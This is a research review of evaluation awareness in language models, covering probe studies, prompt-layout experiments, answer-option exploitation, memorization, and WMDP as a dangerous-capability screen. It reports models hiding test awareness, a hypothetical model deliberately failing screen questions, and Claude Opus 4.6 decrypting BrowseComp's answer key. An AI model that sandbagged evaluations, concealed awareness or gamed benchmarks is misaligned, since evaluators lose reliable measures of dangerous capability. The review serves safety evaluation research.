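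Li and colleagues chose the AUROC partly to guard against priming. If the question raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change. But priming can still distort it if the question makes a model more suspicious of ambiguous real conversations than of obvious tests, whose scores are already near the maximum. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no method based on asking the model can measure the size of the remaining effect.

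The effect of mentioning testing seems to vary between models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, added a statement about being tested to the system prompts of 35 open models. The AUROC fell for 21 models and rose for 14, with changes between -0.102 and +0.077. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, and a statement in a system prompt is not the same as a question at the end. But a mention of testing can evidently change the order of the scores as well as their level.

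Li and colleagues treat the prompted score as an upper bound because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but nobody has verified that it does, and a model could hide its awareness by answering wrongly. The bound also depends on the questions, since better ones raised the score by up to 0.08.

A model's ability to recognize tests when asked may also be a poor guide to how often it mentions them unasked. In the sabotage scenarios of the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling these scenarios from real use,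 by two to three percentage points in some settings. Counting unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model was less able to recognize a test.

### Signals inside the model

Linear probes can be used without asking the model whether it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues applied them to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers (successive stages of computation). For each layer, they subtracted the average activations in deployment contexts from the average in test contexts. They used the difference, which is a direction in the space of activations, as the probe's weights.

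On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the two best probes had AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.816. The researchers had trained the first on that same dataset, so the second is the fairer figure. Random directions scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. Both probe results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same items they reported results on. The probes are also not entirely free of testing vocabulary. One pair of training examples asks the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, and the two versions differ only in whether the answer is yes or no.

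*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares what probes detect in models' activations with what the models write. Six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters each answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, three times. GPT-5.4 rated every answer for signs of evaluation awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, although probes on each model's best layer separated MASK prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

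The two measures were also nearly unrelated across prompts. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. The probe's direction does have some effect on what the models write, though, since pushing activations towards the "test" side raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model.

The same work also tests probes on the Olmo models, which are available at several stages of training. Probes could already separate test prompts from real-use prompts after pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They became more accurate after the first round of fine-tuning and stayed about the same from then on. It is less certain what the probes detect, because Devbunova found that a probe trained in the usual way responds mainly to the format of benchmark questions.

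### Size and training

If recognition grew steadily with model size, developers could predict it for models they have not yet built. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the probes of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the strength of the signal followed a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of the model's size.

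There are several reasons to doubt this trend. The analysis covers four model families with one to five sizes each, so much of the trend comes from comparing different families. It measures how far each probe's AUROC is from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2, which mostly ranks the items the wrong way round, counts as much as one with 0.8. Each model is represented by its best layer, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, citing reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

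Manek included Qwen again and tested more model sizes within each family. The table shows the best probe's AUROC and the share of items that the model classified correctly when asked. Half the items are tests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
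| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Qwen's probe scores go up and down, and Gemma's fall as the models get larger. The smallest Llama has the strongest signal of all, but when asked, it does no better than guessing and gives a usable answer to only 60% of the items. Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorized the dataset. The models could not complete its questions from their opening words, and the questions were less predictable to them than comparable text, so simple memorization does not explain the pattern. Manek studied Gemma 2, while Chaudhary and colleagues studied Gemma 3, so an upward trend may still hold in some families,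 but it does not hold in general.

The largest survey of open models asked them to judge transcripts instead of using probes. Nayan and colleagues gave 37 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 500 of the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues and asked whether each came from a test or real use. Twenty-four models did significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the chats. Models with two billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, while instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. Letting a model reason before it answered made almost no difference.

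These scores are well below the 0.78 to 0.81 that open models reached in EvalDetectBench, but those models are newer, at least some are much larger (one has 397 billion parameters), and the benchmark's transcripts include agent sessions. Nayan and colleagues also found that the best AUROC dropped to 0.622 on prompts Devbunova designed to separate format from purpose. Across their models, how well a model judged transcripts did not correlate significantly with the strength of its probe signal, so one measure cannot be used in place of the other.

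### The reasons that models give

Size may have a clearer effect on which cues a model uses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts and explain their decisions, and had a larger model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the task or artificial details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and roughly 35% of the reasons were that the model recognized a known benchmark or inferred what the prompt was for.

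A stated reason may not be the real one, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two models from the Phi-3 family. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This fits the explanations, since a few tokens are enough to reveal a prompt's format, but its purpose usually depends on the whole text. When another model reworded prompts that the six had classified as tests with high confidence, between 39% and 60% of the verdicts switched to deployment.

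The comparison of five methods provides a broader list of reasons, collected by asking DeepSeek R1 about the user's motive in all 976 transcripts. Whenever its answer treated the prompt as a test, GPT-4.1 condensed the explanation into a short phrase. Software sorted the phrases by similarity into 200 clusters and then into 15 larger groups. Two of those only reflected the wording of the question. The other 13 are:

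1. moral dilemmas and conflicts between values;
2. structured prompts that call for reasoning and synthesis;
3. practical programming exercises;
4. attempts to find security weaknesses or the limits of what the model will do;
5. stereotypes and bias;
6. complicated or contradictory instructions;
7. artificial restrictions on the answer;
8. adversarial prompts;
9. analysis in many steps with the help of tools;
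10. neutrality and toxicity on divisive subjects;
11. hacking and reverse engineering without human help;
12. the bare assignment of a task;
13. difficult academic or cultural research.

The number of groups was a practical choice, and some overlap. Most describe what a prompt is about or what it demands, and none is specifically about lettered answer options. Several, such as programming, research or being given a task, would also fit ordinary work. The list includes explanations for real conversations that the model mistook for tests, so a feature can appear on it without being more common in tests than in deployment.

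## Short templated prompts and multiple-choice questions

A benchmark item differs from a real question in several ways at once. The table below starts with a message someone might type into a chatbot and adds one cue at a time until the message becomes a typical screening item.

| Prompt | Cue added |
|---|---|
| "we moved to the mountains last month and my pasta takes forever now, 15 min instead of 10. is it the altitude or is my stove dying" | none |
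| "why does pasta take so long to cook in the mountains" | no context |
| "Why does pasta take longer to cook at high altitude than at sea level?" | neutral wording |
| "Which of the following best explains why pasta takes longer to cook at high altitude than at sea level? A. Water boils at a lower temperature. B. Water boils at a higher temperature. C. Water absorbs less salt. D. Water evaporates more slowly." | four lettered options |
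| The same text, followed by "Answer with a single letter." | fixed answer instruction |

The first two changes are weak evidence of a test, because many real users give no context and some write carefully. The options are stronger evidence because they include the answer, so the person who wrote them probably knew it already. The final instruction makes the reply easy for a program to check by comparing letters, but nearly useless to a puzzled cook who wanted an explanation. The multiple-choice template in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) ends with a demand for a single letter, written in capitals.

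Singh and Chaudhary used pairs of prompts that resemble the first and last rows. In one pair, the question is the probability of drawing a heart from a standard deck. The first version comes from someone checking an exercise for a tutoring app, and the second is a "Task" with four options and a blank "Answer" line. All the cues change together, so the pair cannot show which one matters.

Lettered options may be more common in real use than they seem. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 7.2% of tasks in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users made public, as multiple-choice style. If lettered options were that common, they would be weak evidence of a test, and an instruction to answer with a single letter might be a better clue. But the analysis sorted chats by task, so its multiple-choice category probably includes questions without lettered options.

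### Separating layout from purpose

In most data, tests have a benchmark layout and real requests do not, so a probe that detects layout is hard to distinguish from one that detects tests. Devbunova separated the two by collecting four groups of prompts:

- test items in benchmark layout, from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems);
- test items in conversational form, which were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue;
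- real requests in conversational form, which were opening messages from ShareGPT;
- real requests in benchmark layout, which DeepSeek-V3 produced by rewriting the ShareGPT messages.

DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the messages by the reasoning they required, and only those that suited one of the three benchmarks were kept. For the MMLU style, it was instructed to write exactly four options, keep the task and the necessary information, leave the correct option unmarked, and avoid any mention of evaluation.

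Devbunova also matched the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT messages for length by dividing the questions into 30 length ranges and drawing the same number of messages from each, which gave 1,076 prompts per group. The rewritten requests were slightly longer than the questions, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

Devbunova recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, at the last token of each prompt in ten layers, and trained linear probes on them. She trained the standard probe to separate benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, the usual contrast in this research. She trained a second probe on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the correct label, and tested it on the 20% of prompts she had held back. The table shows the share of each group that the probes labelled as tests, using layer 24. Other layers gave similar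 results.

| Prompts | Layout | Purpose | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | benchmark | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | conversational | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | conversational | real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | benchmark | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting real requests in benchmark layout raised the share that the standard probe labelled as tests from 0% to 94.5%. Tone does not explain the increase, because the probe still labelled about 0% as tests when DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and impersonal but kept them free-form. Combining an academic tone with benchmark layout gave 88% to 91%, slightly less than layout alone.

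DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answers in the multiple-choice rewrites, which initially hid part of the effect. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% or 95% afterwards.

The experiment shows that layout alone can determine how a standard probe classifies a prompt. It does not show which part of the layout is responsible, because some of the rewrites are word problems without options. Whether the 94.5% are errors is debatable. The requests came from real users, but a person who saw only the rewritten text would probably take it for a test item too. The 0% for MuTual is also unsurprising, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test when the question that follows is left out.

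Devbunova concludes from the second probe that the activations also carry information about purpose, which a probe can find if its training data separate purpose from layout. But the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training data, so the probe may have learned to recognize the sources, for example by MuTual's short lines or DeepSeek's phrasing. Her check on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench supports this doubt. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test, although a probe that had learned what tests are for should have caught some.

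All of this is weak evidence about frontier models. Devbunova studied one small model with linear probes and does not claim that even this model lacks evaluation awareness. Frontier models distinguish full transcripts of tests from those of real use with AUROCs of up to 0.89, which would be hard to achieve from layout alone. But layout is probably still one of their cues. Among the six models Singh and Chaudhary studied, layout accounted for 36% to 44% of the stated reasons in the three smallest and 28% to 34% in the two largest. The share for artificial details such as placeholder names fell more sharply, from more than half to about a third.

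Even a strong model does not always label a conversation with a familiar test layout as a test. When Li and colleagues used a probe question about provenance, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled only about 60% of conversations from MMMLU, a version of MMLU, as tests, compared with at least 95% when the question was about authenticity.

### The same design on more models

Nayan and colleagues gave 5,733 prompts from Devbunova's design to open models and compared how the models scored tests and real requests. They obtained 32 valid runs, some of them from the same model with and without written reasoning. The best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done fairly well on ordinary chat transcripts fell to about chance or below:

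| Model | AUROC on chat transcripts | AUROC with layout controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

A model that scored prompts only by layout would produce this pattern. Suppose it gives every prompt in benchmark layout a score of 0.9 and every other prompt 0.1. If half the tests and half the real requests have benchmark layout, the test scores higher than the real request in a quarter of pairs, lower in a quarter and the same in the rest, so the AUROC is 0.5. If 40% of the tests and 60% of the real requests have that layout, the AUROC falls to 0.40, although the model has not changed. An AUROC below 0.5 may therefore reflect only the mix of prompts, which Nayan and colleagues acknowledge is unbalanced, rather than a tendency to mistake tests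 for real requests and real requests for tests.

The top score, from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, is also weak evidence of sensitivity to purpose. This is one of the smallest models, and it classified only 41.7% of the prompts correctly. At least one of the 32 runs is likely to score well above 0.5 by luck or for some incidental reason.

The same Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models would answer "test" nearly every time on a real multiple-choice screen. They correctly labelled over 90% of the tests in benchmark layout, but almost none of the real requests in that layout. The design includes prompts that are rare in practice, such as real requests that look like exam questions, to find out which cue a model uses.

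Nayan and colleagues also altered items from the Situational Awareness Dataset to see whether a model would still recognize the tests. They added the same text to both test and deployment items. One addition was a request for a reply in a structured data format, with a warning that someone would assess the reasoning. Another was a statement that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing. A third repeated that statement and included an explanation of how training would modify an AI that did not comply. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using a probe trained on unaltered items.

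| Text added | Correct when asked | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| structured reply | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| announcement of testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| announcement and training | 33.8% | 0.991 |

They conclude that the additions disrupt the model's answers but not its internal representation. The claim about the answers needs care, because much of the drop came from the model answering "test" more often. With the plain announcement, the model got 27.5 percentage points more of the test items right and 57 points fewer of the deployment items. The probe could also have succeeded by detecting layout, since the additions left the items themselves unchanged, including any difference in layout between the two kinds.

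The controlled prompts, which vary layout and purpose separately, are a harder test for internal signals. Nayan and colleagues tried probes on them in ten Gemma models, and the best layer of each model had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. Some signal therefore remains, but picking the best of 25 to 47 layers exaggerates it. The average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, they also broke the activations down into many separate features. Two of the features that pointed most strongly towards "test" corresponded to digits and capital letters.

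Even harmless rewording can change a model's answers. In another version of the experiment, a language model chose the best of three neutral paraphrases of each item. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models and rose for some others. A developer who rewords a screen to make it less recognizable cannot assume the change will help with every model.

### Does a reaction to format count as awareness?

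One objection is that the results above show only that language models can detect lettered options, and that calling this awareness is misleading. A ten-line program could separate MMLU questions from chat messages by searching for the letters A to D at the start of a line, and nobody would say that the program knows it is in a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for distinguishing between a model noticing that a prompt looks like a test question and a model inferring that someone intends to evaluate it. A judge model read the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and counted remarks of each kind. On MMLU, the model remarked that the prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of cases and never said that someone intended to evaluate it. On HarmBench, the rates were 0.5% and 14.0%, respectively.

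A model can correctly recognize a test question in deployment, such as one from a student's homework, without supposing that anyone is testing the model. Counting remarks that only identify a test question as evaluation awareness would overstate how often Qwen3.5-27B suspected an evaluation.

Models may not mention much of what they infer, so Donnelly and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to signal evaluations. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The result is a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it.

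The table shows the original model's remarks alongside how often the sign appeared when the system prompt described the model as one of the company's.

| Prompts | "Test question" remarks (original model) | "Evaluation" remarks (original model) | Section sign (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 4.0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
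| SG-Bench (safety), ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| SG-Bench, multiple choice | 3.5% | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| WildChat (real use) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% |

Across all the benchmarks, the sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.42). It was slightly less likely where the original model had remarked on an evaluation (-0.09). Multiple choice raised the rate on SG-Bench from 1.5% to 18.9%, still far below the rate for MMLU, so lettered options alone were not enough, even for a model that relied heavily on this kind of cue.

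The sign depended on more than layout. On the same MMLU questions, the rate fell from 99.7% to 0.1% when the system prompt added that the model was not being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues take this to mean that the model connects the sign with whether it is being evaluated. A statement that the model was in deployment barely changed the rate, leaving it at 98.3%, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model already in use.

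The experiment is less informative about ordinary models. The training documents stated the rule about evaluations outright, so the model unsurprisingly obeyed a sentence saying the rule did not apply. The further training used benchmark items that had received the sign and real chats that had not, which may have strengthened the link between layout and evaluation. The original Qwen3.5-27B may never infer from recognizing a test question that someone is evaluating it.

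A screen can give a wrong result without the model recognizing it as a test. Suppose a model answers pathogen questions badly whenever they have lettered options, but answers the same questions well in conversation. Its score on a multiple-choice screen will understate the help it could give a user, even if it has no idea that evaluators exist.

This reply is correct, but it requires evidence that the model's answers differ between formats, which Devbunova's probes cannot supply.

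The distinction also affects what a developer should do. If a model reacts only to layout, comparing its scores on lettered and open versions of the same questions will reveal the problem. The fault could also show up in real use, because the model will perform worse when students paste in a quiz. A model that infers a prompt's purpose might treat those students normally but still recognize the open version as a test, so changing the format would not solve the problem.

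### Exploiting the answer options

Raman and colleagues studied a different effect of multiple choice, a model's use of the options as information. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, presenting the questions with the options, without them, or with the options shown only after the model had reasoned. In other conditions, models saw only the options, or "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

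Seeing the options helps even an honest guesser, so a fair comparison has to allow for luck. For questions with *k* options, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

*E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k*

where *A_MC* is accuracy with the options and *A_FT* is accuracy without them. Suppose that a model answers 60% of open questions correctly. With four options, it could guess a quarter of the other 40% and reach 70%. If it actually scores 92%, then *E* is 0.22, which means that the options are worth 22 points more than guessing.

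In the study, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which always write out a chain of reasoning first. Working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

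Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer even without the question. Most models beat random guessing when they saw only the options, and every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. Using such clues requires no awareness. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis in which a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions.

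A model can both recognize a test and exploit it in the same answer, though. In the options-only condition with "none of the above", that choice was correct 25% of the time, but reasoning models picked it 56% of the time and other models 30%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question and "none of the above" as a common answer to such questions. They were using knowledge of how people design tests, which is closer to recognizing a test than applying the decision tree's rules is.

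Harder options do not reliably solve the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and its wrong answers are more plausible. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options alone than from MMLU's, but two Mistral models gained more. Reasoning models also exploited MMLU-Pro more successfully than the other models exploited MMLU.

Exploitation usually makes a score too high, which is the safer error for a screen, while a model that recognizes the screen and holds back makes the score too low. The two errors can cancel out. If the model in the example deliberately failed a quarter of the questions it could answer with the options, its score would fall from 92% to 69%. That total would not look unusual, because it is almost exactly what an honest model with the same knowledge would get by guessing when it didn't know the answer. The wrong answers may not help much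 either, since *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the study's 2026 conference version, adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake.

A partial solution is to let the model reason about the open question before showing it the options and asking for a letter. Raman and colleagues found that scores remained a good guide to real ability when models could reason only before they saw the options. This order also keeps the lettered options from influencing the reasoning, although a model could still choose the wrong letter on purpose. The method works less well for reasoning models, which reason again once the options appear.

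Removing the answer options would eliminate both the clues to the answer and one of the clearest signs of a test, but many questions do not make sense without them. Raman and colleagues discarded questions that referred to the options or broke off mid-sentence, which left about 63% of a suite of seven multiple-choice benchmarks and 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Their automatic grader worked only on the remaining questions whose answer was a number, a formula or a short fixed response. For the others, a developer would have to pay human graders or use a language model, which may introduce its own biases.

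## Public benchmarks and the case of WMDP

Layout can make even a new question look like a test. A public benchmark gives a model more clues, because its questions, its answers and articles about it may all have been in the model's training data. One example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which anyone can download and some developers still use to check new models for dangerous knowledge.

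### What WMDP contains

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the test in *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024. The group included researchers from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the University of California, Berkeley, MIT, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. At the time, governments and AI companies were testing for dangerous abilities in private, and each test covered only a few specific scenarios. The group wanted a broad public measure that outside researchers could also use to develop unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.

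WMDP launched with 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 per question. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives a later total of 3,668. The questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry. For each subject, specialists first outlined the stages of an attack, such as gathering information about a target or obtaining materials, and then wrote questions about the knowledge each stage requires.

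A typical item is one or two sentences in the style of a university exam, followed by four lettered options. The options are often full sentences, and some items include a choice such as "Both A and C". An invented item about baking might read: "Why do bakers let dough rest before shaping it? A. To cool the flour. B. To relax the gluten, so that the dough stretches without springing back. C. To dissolve the salt. D. To kill the yeast."

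Li, Pan and colleagues gave models the questions through a widely used testing program that standardizes the prompts. They took as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability. This takes about as little compute as a test can, but the model writes no reasoning that evaluators could search for verbalized awareness.

WMDP tests proxies for dangerous knowledge because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or is a component of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the whole set under US export controls.

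A proxy is useful only if models that know the neighbouring facts also tend to know the dangerous ones. To check this, Li, Pan and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, but both sets were multiple-choice, so a model that did badly only because of the format would have done badly on both.

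According to Li, Pan and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. That makes WMDP a natural screening evaluation, since a low score would justify stopping further tests.

### Who uses it and what models score

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions WMDP as one of the benchmarks into which the company builds outside safety standards. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from 2026, the company treats WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as "safety-threshold evaluations" and runs them with the model's safeguards switched off. WMDP is also listed in xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, published in August.

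Amazon also uses WMDP. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it among the automated benchmarks that the company ran on Nova Premier, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) includes its biology and chemistry parts. But Amazon does not seem to rely on WMDP alone. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the company combines automated benchmarks with expert red-teaming and studies of human participants to judge whether a model exceeds the company's thresholds. WMDP is a cheap part of this testing, but it may not determine whether Amazon runs the rest.

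Scores have risen a long way since the launch. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (as tested in 2024) | 65.5% | 42.9% | not tested |
| Yi-34B (as tested in 2024) | 76.3% | 45.8% | not tested |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 90.9% | not reported | 87.3% |

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports WMDP scores of 60% for human experts and around 87% for OpenAI's o1. If the expert figure applies to the biology questions, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, already scored higher than experts when WMDP came out. Experts probably score lower than their skill would suggest because the questions cover many specialties, while a language model was trained on some text about all of them. Beating experts on WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a model could replace an expert.

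xAI describes Grok 4.5's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", and so does not treat a biology score of 90.9% as crossing the line. This fits the principle that a high score does not prove danger. But a score that high cannot clear a model either. WMDP can still clear small or specialized models, and for the strongest ones a developer has to rely on other evidence. Anthropic's biological tests for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, include long virology tasks, red-teaming and trials with human participants.

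Researchers also still use WMDP for its other purpose, testing unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports experiments in which lower WMDP scores count as success. Every such study adds to the published text about the benchmark, and future models may train on that text.

### Right answers without the questions

A high WMDP score can come partly from clues in the answer options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering a model's training data would keep it ignorant of dangerous biology, so they needed to know how much of a WMDP score reflects knowledge. They gave three open models the answer options for all 1,273 biology questions without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. Always picking the longest option is correct 46% of the time.

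All three models answered 405 of the questions (31.8%) correctly. If their successes had been unrelated, they would all have been right on only about 179, so they were evidently responding to much the same features of the options.

Recall is an unlikely explanation for these results. The model that did best, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly has no training data from after December 2023, about three months before WMDP's release. But the models may not have relied on style alone. Sometimes only one of the four options is a true statement, and a model that knows some biology can pick it out without seeing the question.

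Scores from O'Brien and colleagues' models suggest that both explanations are partly right. They trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data filtered to remove text containing terms related to dangerous biology.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

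Filtering lowered the score by 24 percentage points on the shortcut questions but by only 9 on the others. If the shortcut questions depended only on style, filtering should have made little difference to them, so many of them seem to draw on knowledge. The filtered model still got 49% of them right, about twice the rate of guessing, which suggests that clues in the options also helped.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version without options in the prompt. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. After they excluded 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the remaining 1,076. The prompt still opens with an instruction to complete biology questions, followed by the labels "Question" and "Answer",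 so it still does not resemble a message from a user.

### Four ways of knowing a public question

A model can be familiar with a public benchmark in several ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| What the model does | A sign of it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | A correct answer that does not follow from the model's reasoning | The answer in the training data |
| Recalls the item | The model completes the question from its opening words | The question in the training data |
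| Names the benchmark | The model says which test the question comes from | Text about the benchmark, in the training data or on the web |
| Recognizes the type | The model calls a new question a test question | Experience with similar questions |

A model may recall an answer without recognizing that it has seen the question before, which inflates the score but need not involve evaluation awareness. A model can also infer from a question's type that it is probably part of a test, even if it has never seen that question.

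The clearest evidence that models recall answers comes from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* reproduces the model's solution to a problem that asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written as a fraction. The model arrived at 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it gave the sum as 237, which is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization. It searched the training data and found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models remained despite its attempts to remove them.

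That case does not show whether the model also recognized the problem. Manek's completion check tests directly for recall of an item, and the Qwen models failed it. Recent models have had the opportunity to learn WMDP's items. Grok 4.6's main training data extend to January 2026, almost two years after the benchmark's release. The benchmark can be downloaded, and articles such as *Deep Ignorance* print several of the questions with their answers. A score like Grok 4.5's could therefore include recalled answers, but the score alone can't show how many.

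### A model that named its benchmark

The best-known case of a model identifying a benchmark involves BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which an agent searches the web for hard-to-find facts. According to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the published answer key.

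Anthropic described the case in March 2026 and corrected the model's scores. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an improved detection system had found more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. It found three more when a single agent worked on each problem, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together, it found 11. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

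The effect on the scores was therefore tiny, and the model usually didn't need the leaked answers. An unintended solution doesn't always involve naming the benchmark, since an agent searching the web can find a leaked answer by accident. Still, the case shows that a strong model that suspects it is being tested can identify the particular benchmark and use its name to find more information.

A model has far fewer ways to identify the benchmark in a WMDP run than in a BrowseComp run. In the original WMDP set-up, the model sees one question, has no web access and writes nothing, so it would have to recognize the benchmark from memory. BrowseComp is also expensive to run, because the agent may take many steps on each problem. The BrowseComp case is therefore better evidence about public benchmarks than about cheap ones.

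Other evidence that models name known benchmarks is less direct. Singh and Chaudhary reported a figure of roughly 35% for the larger models, but they counted recognition of a known benchmark together with inferences about a prompt's purpose. The figure is therefore only an upper limit on how often those models cited a known benchmark.

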